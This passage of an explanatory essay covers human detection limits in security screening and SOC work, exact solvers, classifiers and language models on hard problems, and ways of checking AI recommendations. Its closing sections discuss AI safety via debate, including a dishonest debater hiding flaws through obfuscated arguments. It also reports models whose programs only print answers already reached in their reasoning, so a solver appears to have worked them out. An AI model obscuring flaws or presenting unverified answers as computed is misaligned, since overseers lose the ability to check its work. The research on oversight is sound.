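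Experience lets people remember several related details as one item. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds. A master could put back about 16 pieces from memory and a beginner about four, but the master lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Similarly, an experienced SOC analyst may remember a burst of failed logins, a successful login and a new administrator account as one familiar pattern. An unfamiliar intrusion with six traces exceeds what most people can hold in mind, even without a few hundred unrelated alerts in between. Notes and software that groups related alerts can make up for much of this limitation.

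### Time on watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study people who watched displays for long periods. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and report the rare occasions when it made a double jump. Detections fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Short breaks restored performance.

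European rules for airport screeners reflect the same concern. Screeners should normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least ten, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that this limit did not come from research on baggage screening and probably came from laboratory studies of vigilance. Searching for a gun among clothes and cables differs from vigilance tasks such as watching for a pointer to jump.

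*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) reports an experiment in which screeners did a simulated 60-minute task. Their performance did not fall, with or without breaks, but breaks made them less distressed.

Buser and colleagues ran a four-month trial at an international airport. Twenty-two screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others worked for about 20. Together they looked at 436,512 images. The researchers measured detection with threat image projection, software that inserts fictional weapons into images of real bags. On average, both groups found about 86 per cent of the inserted weapons.

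Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when images came quickly. As they worked longer, the screeners also sped up and sent fewer bags for a search. An earlier airport study by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez found a similar pattern. Detection stayed steady at slower rates, but when screeners looked at more than 5.4 images a minute, they found 94 per cent of the inserted weapons at first, 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30, so the share they missed more than doubled.

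Buser and colleagues favour the explanation that people save effort by deciding more quickly and reporting fewer threats. If boredom were the main cause, screeners should have got worse when they had little to do, and simply running out of mental energy should have made them slower, not faster. On this evidence, an employer might gain more by limiting the pace of work than its length, though differences between individual screeners mattered more than either pace or length.

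The trial was an easy test of long sessions. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and those in the 60-minute group averaged only 35 minutes. They also worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and only about 15 per cent of the images came at a pace classed as high. A SOC analyst on an eight-hour night shift has a harder job in all these respects, so the results may not carry over.

### Why people miss rare targets

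When threats are rare, people miss a larger share of them. This low-prevalence effect became widely known through a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

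Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons. People may become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. Researchers calculate

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a screener finds 89 per cent of weapons and wrongly stops 11 per cent of harmless bags. The sensitivity is 2.5 and the criterion is 0. If the screener then demands more evidence, they might find 69 per cent of weapons and wrongly stop 2.3 per cent of harmless bags. The sensitivity is still 2.5, but the criterion has risen to 0.75.

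*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not clearly change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts and the researchers could not obtain data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

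Demanding more evidence can be reasonable. If 10 bags in 1,000 contain a weapon, it cuts the false alarms of the screener in the example from about 109 to 23 but raises missed weapons from one to three. That is about 86 fewer needless searches and two more misses, so the change is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a needless search. Missing a bomb on an aircraft is obviously worse than that, but the screener sees the queue of passengers every day and may never see a bomb.

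Feedback after every image made the shift larger, so Caruso and colleagues suspect that laboratory experiments exaggerate the effect for people who seldom get feedback, which would include many SOC analysts. Experts need prompt feedback to develop good intuitions, but when threats are rare, nearly all of it confirms that they were right to find nothing.

People also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that some misses are slips: people who have pressed the "nothing there" button hundreds of times sometimes press it too soon.

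Most experiments use targets that appear in 2 to 5 per cent of images, far more often than attacks appear among alerts. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, got closer to realistic rates with millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. Players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Inexperience may account for some of this difference, because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. Screeners may also have had little chance to learn what an unusual bomb looks like.

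*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions much higher miss rates at real checkpoints, up to 95 per cent for baggage screeners. That figure comes from covert tests of American airports whose results leaked to the press in 2015. Because the testers also hid items on their bodies, it doesn't measure how often people miss a weapon in an X-ray image, nor does it show how much of the failure came from the rarity of threats.

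### Attempts to make people find rare targets

Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed in the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Researchers tracked people's eyes and showed them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, forced them to wait before answering, and filmed them while they searched, but none of this removed the effect. Adding a second searcher doubles the labour and has had mixed results in experiments.

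One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. Researchers asked people to pick the object that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. But this method produces a suspicious object in every bag. When another team then asked people whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect came back.

The more practical approach is to make targets less rare. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. Adding 50 practice displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered among the others, helped people find more of the real targets without noticeably increasing false alarms. The earlier experiment that inspired this one used guns and knives and also improved detection, but increased false alarms.

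In further experiments, people looked for either a T or an O, and the target in the practice displays was usually the same letter. The more often a letter appeared in practice, the more the practice helped people find it. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at shapes resembling the usual practice target, but did not search more thoroughly or lower their criterion.

If this applies at airports, inserting pictures of handguns helps screeners find handguns but does little to help them find a bomb of a new design. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some inserted images look unrealistic, so a screener might learn to recognise the insertion instead of the weapon. High scores on inserted weapons, such as the 86 per cent in the airport trial, may therefore overstate how well screeners would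 find real ones.

A SOC could use the same method by inserting simulated attacks among its alerts. Reviewing fifty a day at five minutes each would take more than four hours of analysts' time, and the results with letters suggest that analysts would mainly get better at finding the attacks the SOC simulated.

### What analysts do when they cannot keep up

Ndichu and colleagues describe how SOC analysts cope with too many alerts by writing suppression rules, which hide whole categories of alert, and skimming the rest by the severity score that the software assigns. SOC staff also change the rules that generate the alerts. *Alert Alchemy*, based on interviews with 17 network-monitoring professionals, found that the number of alerts and false positives was among the factors that guided how teams managed those rules. A team can therefore remove a rule because it is noisy, even if it is the only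 one that would detect a certain attack.

These interviews show that the habits exist but not how common they are. Vendors' surveys offer numbers, though weak ones. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security and IT staff commissioned by Prophet Security, which sells AI software for investigating alerts. Respondents said that their organisations left an average of 28 per cent of alerts uninvestigated, and 40 per cent said they had disabled detection rules, or considered it, for lack of staff. The question does not separate teams that disabled a rule from teams that only thought about it.

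The same respondents said an investigation takes 75 minutes on average. At that rate, an organisation that received 500 alerts a day and investigated 72 per cent of them would need about 56 analysts on duty every day. Respondents probably gave the time for a full investigation but counted alerts they had only glanced at as investigated. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) reports another vendor's survey of 168 people at a trade fair, in which 26 per cent named false positives and low-priority alerts as their biggest waste of time. Both surveys relied on self-reports rather than observation of people at work.

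Skimming by severity is reasonable for a team that can't open every alert. The nine analysts can check 864 of 10,000 alerts, so if they chose at random, they would have about a 9 per cent chance of opening any particular one. If half of the alerts from real attacks are among the 864 most severe, skimming raises the chance of opening any given alert from a real attack to 50 per cent. But the team never opens alerts below the cut-off, so an intruder whose steps all look minor can remain unseen for as long as the team keeps skimming this way. Attackers can also deliberately set off large numbers of harmless alerts to occupy the analysts who might otherwise notice the attack.

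## What AI systems compute better than people, and where they meet the same limits

"AI" refers to software that works in very different ways, and three kinds matter most for security decisions. Exact solvers search for an answer that meets a list of conditions. Classifiers and rankers learn from past cases. A trained classifier can score all 10,000 of a SOC's daily alerts within seconds, treating the last exactly like the first, but it can't plan a maintenance window. Language models produce text, and as agents they also write and run programs.

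### Exact solvers

Integer programming solvers handle problems with quantities, such as choosing patches or assigning interceptors. Like Bertsimas and Paskov's program for interceptors, they first allow fractional choices, which gives a limit that no real plan can beat. In the patching example, the limit is 21 units of risk removed, by applying all of patch A and four-fifths of B. The solver then splits the problem into cases. Without A, the best plan is B and C, which removes 20. With A, the limit is still 21, which is above 20, so the solver has to split that case again and finds that no real plan removes more than 13. On larger problems, these limits let the solver skip most cases.

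Satisfiability solvers handle conditions that are either met or not. Suppose a planner must install patch A or patch B on a server, A requires C, and A and C can't run together. The solver first tries installing A. That requires C, which conflicts with A, so the solver records that A must be left out. This eliminates half of all possible selections, however many other patches are on the list, and means B must be installed. Modern solvers often repeat this cycle millions of times, trying a choice, working out its consequences and ruling out combinations that fail.

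If an exact solver finishes, its answer is correct for the conditions it received. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers in the main track of this annual contest must support every answer with a certificate, evidence that lets someone check the answer without solving the problem again.

Solvers usually fail by running out of time or memory. Under its rules, the competition includes at least 300 problems, and the main-track winner in 2026 finished 276 of them within 5,000 seconds each, according to KIT (2026), a German university that enters a solver called Mallob. With 32 processor cores and up to 1,000 seconds per problem, Mallob finished 300. With 800 cores and up to 200 seconds per problem, which allows five times as much computing in total, it finished 301.

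### Classifiers and rankers

A classifier learns from cases people have already labelled, such as old alerts marked "attack" or "harmless". Training adjusts the weight of each feature, or of combinations of features, until the classifier's scores fit the labels. The classifier then scores each new alert with a fixed amount of arithmetic. A SOC can send every alert above some score to an analyst, or rank the alerts and start at the top.

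A classifier labels alerts quickly because it does no search, but there is no guarantee that any single label is correct. Testing measures how often the classifier is right on average, and that average holds only while new cases resemble the test cases.

A classifier can also do well on a test for the wrong reasons. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) cites StarCoder2, a model that researchers trained to find vulnerable code. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of vulnerabilities found, was 0.68 on one data set but 0.03 on a more accurate one. Much of the earlier success had come from errors in the data.

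### From 12 items to 10,000

The knapsack problem allows a direct comparison between people and solvers. With 10 or 12 items, the people in Murawski and Bossaerts's experiment found the best load in 37 per cent of attempts. *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems* (da Silva, de Queiroz and Schouery, 2026) reports tests of a new solver, RECORD, on 31,800 knapsacks of 20 to 10,000 items. RECORD found the best load for every one within the 20-minute limit. COMBO, a solver from 1999, did too, so the machine's advantage on this problem is not new.

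Both solvers build up loads item by item and discard any partial load that weighs at least as much as another without being worth more. This usually leaves few to keep track of. But in 2022 another team built 3,240 knapsacks of only 400 to 1,200 items, with nearly equal value-to-weight ratios, so that very few partial loads were clearly worse than others. After two hours, 263 remained unsolved. All 263 had a capacity of 10 billion, and da Silva and colleagues estimate that the number of partial loads a solver must keep is about a tenth of the capacity, or a billion here. A computer's memory gives it a huge advantage over a person, but a hard instance can still fill it.

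RECORD is several times faster than COMBO on this collection. COMBO sometimes gave wrong answers because it rounded very long numbers, so the researchers had to correct its arithmetic before comparing the two. An exact solver's guarantee therefore depends on correct code as well as correct mathematics.

NP-hardness limits a neural network as much as any other fast method. Machines can still use much better methods than people do, and AI now helps to invent them. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote satisfiability solvers from 2024 and tested the results. The resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), an agent wrote a solver from scratch that handled nearly as many test problems as two established ones, though only for one type of logic. Such improvements make more instances solvable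 in practice, but the hardest ones can still take exponentially long.

### Language models on the hardest instances

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, doing a limited amount of computation for each. To work through a long search, it has to write the search out. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested this on simple tasks, such as finding the majority value in a list. With written reasoning turned off, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 quickly fell to the level of guessing as the lists grew. With reasoning on, the model was almost always right, but the number of tokens it wrote grew in proportion to the length of the list. If a problem needs exponentially many steps, a model that works only in text needs exponentially many tokens.

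Researchers have often tested language models on satisfiability problems, because they can control how hard the problems are. People do worst near the threshold between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable problems, and early results suggested that language models do too. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, turned satisfiability problems into menus from which a model had to choose dishes that suited everyone's likes and dislikes. Each problem had at most 10 variables, and so at most 1,024 combinations to try. Near the threshold, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of the time answered only about 10 per cent of the problems correctly.

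DeepSeek R1, which wrote out long chains of reasoning, did better near the threshold than the others on easy menus. It explored options and backtracked, much as a solver does. Later in 2025, *BeyondBench* reported that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both solved a problem with 12 variables and 52 conditions, very close to the threshold. That is a single example, but the earlier failures on 10 variables no longer reflected what newer models could do.

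The results were less clear for larger problems. Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-5, random problems with 75 variables. Most models called nearly every problem satisfiable, so their accuracy was high below the threshold and close to zero well above it. Solvers have the most trouble at the threshold, but none of the models did.

Zhang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical problems, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model got both right, so that always giving the same answer would score zero. Random guessing would succeed on 25 per cent of pairs. GPT-5 got 79 per cent of pairs right with 25 variables and 35 per cent with 50, though only about a fifth of its runs with 50 variables finished. It did much better on the easy version of the problem, which has two variables per condition instead of three.

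Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, objects that tests near the threshold mix up how hard a problem is for a solver with how many conditions it has per variable. A model could react to the number of conditions per variable without doing any search, because that number is visible on the page. Verma therefore compared unsatisfiable problems with almost the same number of conditions per variable but very different difficulty for a solver. At about 60 variables, a solver reached a median of 5,550 dead ends on the hard type and 117 on the easy type.

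How hard a problem was for a solver did not predict the models' mistakes. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 did 20 and 17 percentage points better on the easy type, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. Wording mattered more for Llama 3.3, which correctly judged all five problems of another type in their usual form, but only about 7 per cent of copies in which Verma had renamed the variables and shuffled the conditions. Input order can also affect a solver, but it does not change the solver's answer.

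The evidence from 2026 doesn't support a general rule that language models fail most near the threshold. Size, wording and a tendency to answer "satisfiable" explain many of the failures, and results differ greatly between models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models began to fail satisfiability problems at the third level of difficulty, while GPT-5 Pro solved every problem up to the sixth. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what those models can do.

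### Models that write code or call a solver

An agent doesn't have to search in text. It can write a search program, or describe the problem to an exact solver and let the solver do the work. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, compared these approaches on 4,577 instances of 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems, with a limit of 256 seconds per instance. In one condition, the model wrote its own search in the programming language Python. In the other two, it described the problem to the same solver, either through Python or in MiniZinc, a specialised language for stating conditions. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were:

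| Method | Correct | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own search in Python | 63.4% | 14.7% | 21.9% |
| Solver, through Python | 70.2% | 8.4% | 21.4% |
| Solver, through MiniZinc | 52.2% | 4.3% | 43.5% |

The wrong answers include plans that met every condition but weren't the best. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also got its best result, 71.6 per cent correct, when it used the solver through Python.

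Nearly all the missing answers were timeouts. The share without an answer doubles between the last two rows, although both use the same solver on the same problems. Much of that increase must come from how the model wrote the problems down rather than from the size of the search, since a clumsy description can make an easy problem slow to solve.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to make their programs faster. The typical gain was at most 12 per cent, and many programs became slower. DeepSeek-V3.2's share of correct answers using Python and the solver fell from 43.9 to 36.5 per cent. Some programs contained shortcuts that the model had not proved valid, such as a limit on the answer that excluded the correct one.

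Tools don't always help AI models. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) reports that mathematical software raised the share of problems solved by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 from 66.2 to 73.7 per cent, although 22.6 per cent of the model's calls to the software timed out. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), models that could run code tried to check every possibility, ran out of time, and generally did worse than when they couldn't run code.

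A model may search for a solution itself even when it is supposed to leave the search to a solver. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 cases in which three models were told only to translate a problem into a program. In 85 per cent, the model also tried out solutions in its written reasoning. Most of the programs then computed the answer from scratch, but 9 per cent reused some or all of the answer from the reasoning.

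An operator who sees such a program run may think that a solver has worked out the answer, when the program is only printing one the model had already reached. In 19 cases, a program printed a wrong answer from the model's reasoning. Among 84 programs that did their own search after the model's reasoning had produced a wrong answer, about a third still got the right one. Amonkar and colleagues remedied this by replacing the numbers in the problem with placeholders until the program ran, which removed 97 per cent of the solving in the models' reasoning without reducing accuracy.

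### A correct answer to the wrong problem

Suppose patch B restarts the payroll server, and the operator knows that payroll runs tonight, but nobody has entered this into the planning tool. The solver recommends B and C, which remove 20 units of risk, and proves that no plan removes more. The proof is valid for the problem the solver received, but payroll rules out B tonight, so the best plan is A alone, which removes 13.

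A failed search is easier to notice than the missing payroll rule. An exact solver that runs out of time reports this, and an integer programming solver can also report how far it got, for instance that it has found a plan worth 18 units and that no plan can be worth more than 20. The operator can then accept the plan, simplify the problem or allow more time, although more computing power would not supply the missing rule.

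Leaving out a condition can also make the result look better. Any plan that meets all the conditions still qualifies when one is removed, so the best total either stays the same or rises. Here it rises from 13 to 20. An operator who compares planning tools by the totals they report may therefore choose the one that leaves out the most conditions.

Language models often leave out conditions when they translate a problem. Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers from programs that used the solver through Python, and traced every one to a mistranslation of the problem. In 38 per cent, the model had dropped one or two conditions from a long description. In another 36 per cent, the program and the checking software interpreted the answer format differently, which may be partly the test's fault. In 16 per cent, the model had recognised a famous problem and solved that one instead. The rest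 came from misread codes, such as a zero with a special meaning in the data.

People write incomplete descriptions too. The basic interceptor formula requires the defender to use every weapon, and Pytlak and colleagues point out that nobody does this when weapons far outnumber threats. Suppose ten interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, face one threat worth 10. After three shots, the threat's expected surviving value is 0.08. Firing the other seven can't save more than that, but the formula still requires it, which leaves nothing for a second raid.

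Software can catch some of these mistakes. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), a language model describes the problem and a solver looks for an answer. If none exists, the system finds a small set of conditions that contradict one another and has the model compare them with the original text. This can reveal a condition that the model invented or made too strict. It would not reveal the missing payroll rule, because leaving a condition out never creates a contradiction.

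For a classifier, the labels are the description of the problem. If a SOC labels an old alert "attack" whenever an analyst escalated it, the classifier learns to predict what analysts escalate. Any real attack whose alert an analyst wrongly closed becomes a training example of a harmless alert.

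## What it takes to check an AI's recommendation

Suppose a planning tool recommends patches B and C for tonight's 10-hour window. An operator can confirm that they fit by adding their durations, 5 hours each. Confirming that no other selection would remove more risk takes more work. Neither check would show that payroll runs tonight, because the tool's figures don't include that.

### Finding a plan and checking one

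Many tasks are easier to check than to do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give the example of a robot's backflip, which people can judge even if they couldn't make the robot do it. They compare such tasks to problems in NP, whose solutions can be hard to find but are quick to check. This suggests a simple division of labour, in which software searches for a plan and a person checks it.

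Suppose the tool has picked 15 patches from a list of 40, subject to 30 conditions such as "A requires C". It had to find this plan among about 1.1 trillion possible selections, but the operator can check it by adding up 15 durations and 15 amounts of risk, then going through the 30 conditions. That might take ten minutes by hand, or an instant with a short program that shares no code with the planning tool.

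### Proving that no plan is better

This check shows that the plan works, but not that it is the best one. Proving that it is the best requires showing that no other selection removes more risk. With three patches, an operator can do this with two cases. Any plan with A removes 13 units of risk, because nothing else fits, and any plan without A removes at most 20. Those two cases are a certificate that 20 is the best possible total. With 40 patches and many conditions, the certificate may need millions of cases.

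*A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) describes the same imbalance in satisfiability. Anyone can quickly check a combination that meets every condition. But when no combination does, the certificates that current solvers produce can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If short, easily checked certificates always existed, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check with the right evidence, and most researchers doubt that the two are equal.

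Some certificates are enormous. The certificate for one proof, found by a solver in 2016, filled 389 terabytes. The proof shows that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are sorted into two groups, at least one group will contain three numbers a, b and c where a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that reconstructing the proof took 508 days of processor time, converting it into a more detailed form took 871 days, and checking it took 2,608 days.

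Checking a solution can take less processor time than finding it. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) describes a geometry theorem with 174 terabytes of certificates. On a sample of the work, checking took about a quarter as much processor time as solving, although the sampled pieces were smaller than average.

A second program, rather than a person, reads such a certificate, and the operator then relies on that program instead of the solver. This is still an improvement, because a checker can be much simpler than a solver. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, warn that integer programming solvers can return wrong results because they round numbers or contain bugs. They propose certificates that list statements a program can check one by one using a few rules. SCIP, a widely used solver, can now write these certificates. According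 to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), the extra work takes no longer than solving the problem.

Security decisions often depend on claims that something doesn't exist. A defender who has blocked several exploits wants to know that no route to the database remains. In a finished attack graph, a computer can check this quickly by marking every state the intruder can still reach and confirming that none includes access to the database. Building the graph is the hard part. If a network has 40 features that an intruder can switch on or off, such as whether one machine trusts another, it has about 1.1 trillion possible states. A program may have to search a large share of them to show that the intruder can't reach the database. Even then, the result covers only the exploits that someone listed.

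An intelligence analyst has a similar problem when trying to show that no other explanation of 20 reports is more probable than the leading one. A single better explanation would refute the claim, but confirming it can mean comparing about a million combinations of true and false reports. Even that comparison won't reveal the real explanation if it involves something nobody included in the model.

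### Getting within 5 per cent of the best

An operator rarely needs proof that a plan is the best. It is often enough to know that no plan could be much better, which an operator can see by comparing the value of a solver's best plan so far with the limit that the solver reports. The gap between them is

gap = (limit − value of the plan) / limit

For the three patches, the limit is 21 units and B and C remove 20, so this plan is at most 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, below the best possible total. To check this limit by hand, an operator sorts the patches by risk removed per hour, goes down the list until the window is full, and counts only the part of the last patch that fits. That takes a few minutes even for 40 patches, and the operator doesn't need to know how the tool found its plan.

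The limit remains valid when the real problem has more conditions, because extra conditions cannot raise the best total. An operator can therefore compare a complicated plan with the limit from a simplified problem. But that limit may be too high to be useful. If payroll rules out B, for example, patch A alone is the best plan, but a limit of 21 shows only that it is within 38 per cent of the best.

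One way to get a limit for interceptors is to let the defender split each one between threats. In the earlier example with two interceptors and two threats, this gives a surviving value of about 4.43, while the best real plan leaves 4.8. Because of this gap, the limit isn't enough to show that the plan is the best, although it is. Pytlak and colleagues explain that with such imprecise limits, a solver has to work through a very large number of cases, which is why newer programs choose between whole patterns of interceptors.

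Limits on how good a plan can be also help people judge rules of thumb. Ahuja and colleagues pointed out that, without exact methods, nobody could estimate how good the existing rules of thumb for assigning interceptors were. Using such limits, they found almost optimal plans for 200 weapons and 200 targets within seconds.

A plan can prevent almost as much damage as the best plan and still let through much more. Suppose a raid could do 1,000 units of damage, a plan prevents 950, and no plan could prevent more than 990. The plan is within about 4 per cent of the best, but it lets through 50 units when the best plan might let through only 10. An air battle manager should ask for the gap in the damage that gets through, as well as in the damage prevented.

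### Six thousand options

Even easy checks become impractical when there are too many of them. In a US Air Force experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, as Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. At 30 seconds per option, an operator would need more than 50 hours to review what one tool produced.

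Reviewing all 6,000 options wouldn't make them safe either. If a fifth were unworkable and the operator spotted 90 per cent of those, they would still approve 120 unworkable options. Checking a random sample is more useful for judging the tool than for judging the option the operator picks. If 20 randomly chosen options all turn out to be workable, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 14 per cent of the full list is unworkable, but the option they pick could still be unworkable.

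The operator needs only one good option per problem. The tool could discard any option that breaks a listed condition, and any that another option matches or beats on every measure. If it then showed the top three for each of the 20 problems, the operator could review them in half an hour. The ranking would be very important, because the operator would never see the other 5,940 options. A longer list would not protect against a factor the tool leaves out, because that factor would be missing from its assessment of all 6,000.

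### Goals, values and missing conditions

Software can check a plan against a list of conditions, but it can't check whether the list is complete. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some plans in the Air Force experiment had subtle faults, such as not allowing for the kind of sensor that suited the weather. Someone who knows the weather and the sensors can spot this fault, but a program will miss it if the list doesn't include that condition.

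Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only when they help the person verify the recommendation. A note that B and C "remove the most risk" gives an operator nothing to check. If the tool instead listed every condition it used, the operator might notice that payroll is missing.

People also have to judge the inputs to the interceptor formula, which are how much each threat matters and how likely each shot is to succeed. A solver can't check whether these numbers are right, but it can calculate how wrong they would have to be to change the best plan. In the two-threat example, A is worth 10, B is worth 6, and the best plan is to fire interceptor 1 at B and interceptor 2 at A. If A were worth more than 17.5, the defender should fire both at A instead. The best plan would also change if interceptor 2's chance of stopping A,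 assumed to be 70 per cent, were below 47.5 per cent.

An air battle manager can't redo the optimisation for a large raid in their head. But they can judge whether letting threat A through would be nearly three times as bad as letting threat B through, and whether a chance estimated at 70 per cent could really be below half.

### Questioning a stronger solver

When a certificate is too long to read, a checker can ask questions instead. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a statement is true. The verifier doesn't trust the prover and chooses some of its questions at random. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, but the verifier will very probably reject a false one, whatever the prover answers. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that such proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with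 limited memory but no limit on time.

Random questions work well only if mistakes are easy to hit. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person checking a conference schedule that a language model has declared free of conflicts. The person draws one requirement at random, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and compares it with the records. If one of *J* requirements fails, each draw has a 1/*J* chance of finding it. The chance that the flawed schedule survives *n* draws is

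(1 − 1/*J*)^*n*

With 50 requirements, the person needs 149 draws to get this below 5 per cent. Checking all 50 in order would be quicker and would leave no doubt. If five requirements failed, 29 draws would be enough, and if half failed, five draws would be enough.

Human error makes a long review less useful. Suppose the person does 99 per cent of checks correctly and rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails. The rule that Zhang and colleagues propose would then require 150 draws. Even if the model answered every question properly, the guaranteed chance of accepting a flawless schedule would be only about 22 per cent.

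Interactive proofs for mathematical problems avoid this by making a mistake show up almost anywhere the verifier checks. The prover and verifier turn the conditions into a polynomial, an expression such as *x*² + 3*x*, so that a false claim about the conditions becomes a false claim about the polynomial. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 10 are equal for at most ten values of *x*. If the verifier picks *x* at random from a million values, a false claim that two such polynomials are the same has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing.

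Czerner and colleagues built a system of this kind for satisfiability. Compared with conventional certificates, it sped up the verifier by several orders of magnitude and slowed the prover by a roughly constant factor. However, their prover uses a method from the 1960s that is far slower than modern solvers, so the system isn't yet practical.

These methods need an exact mathematical statement of the problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends them to computations that also consult human judgement or a database. One version works if the result would stay the same when a small share of the consulted answers were wrong, because the verifier can then spot-check those answers. No method can efficiently verify every such computation, since a single wrong answer sometimes changes the result. A rough estimate of how many of a company's 10,000 servers lack a patch would meet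 the requirement, but checking whether an intruder controls any of them would not, because the result may depend on one server.

### Two AIs and a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems give their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers meant debate as a way to train AI systems, but an operator could also use it to examine a recommendation.

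In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, whereas a judge who only checks one system's answer is limited to NP. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers, and the same method would work on log records. Suppose an AI system claims that an intruder left 37 traces in a million records, and gives a total for each half of the records. If 37 is wrong, at least one of the two totals is wrong, and the opponent points to that half. The first system then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single record, which the judge reads.

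In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little a judge may need to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a faulty one. For a computation with a billion elementary steps, the judge needs about 33 bits (yes-or-no pieces of information), about 30 to locate the step and three to check it.

Playing a debate perfectly could require an impossible amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest system can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with no computational limits. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. The debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that people could in principle check, even if checking it would take them a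 very long time.

If debaters can leave parts of the argument unwritten, a dishonest one can break a claim into so many difficult parts that the opponent knows one is false but can't tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with it. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. An estimator that can't locate a bug in a program can therefore give low probabilities where bugs are likely, and the prover has to supply convincing tests.

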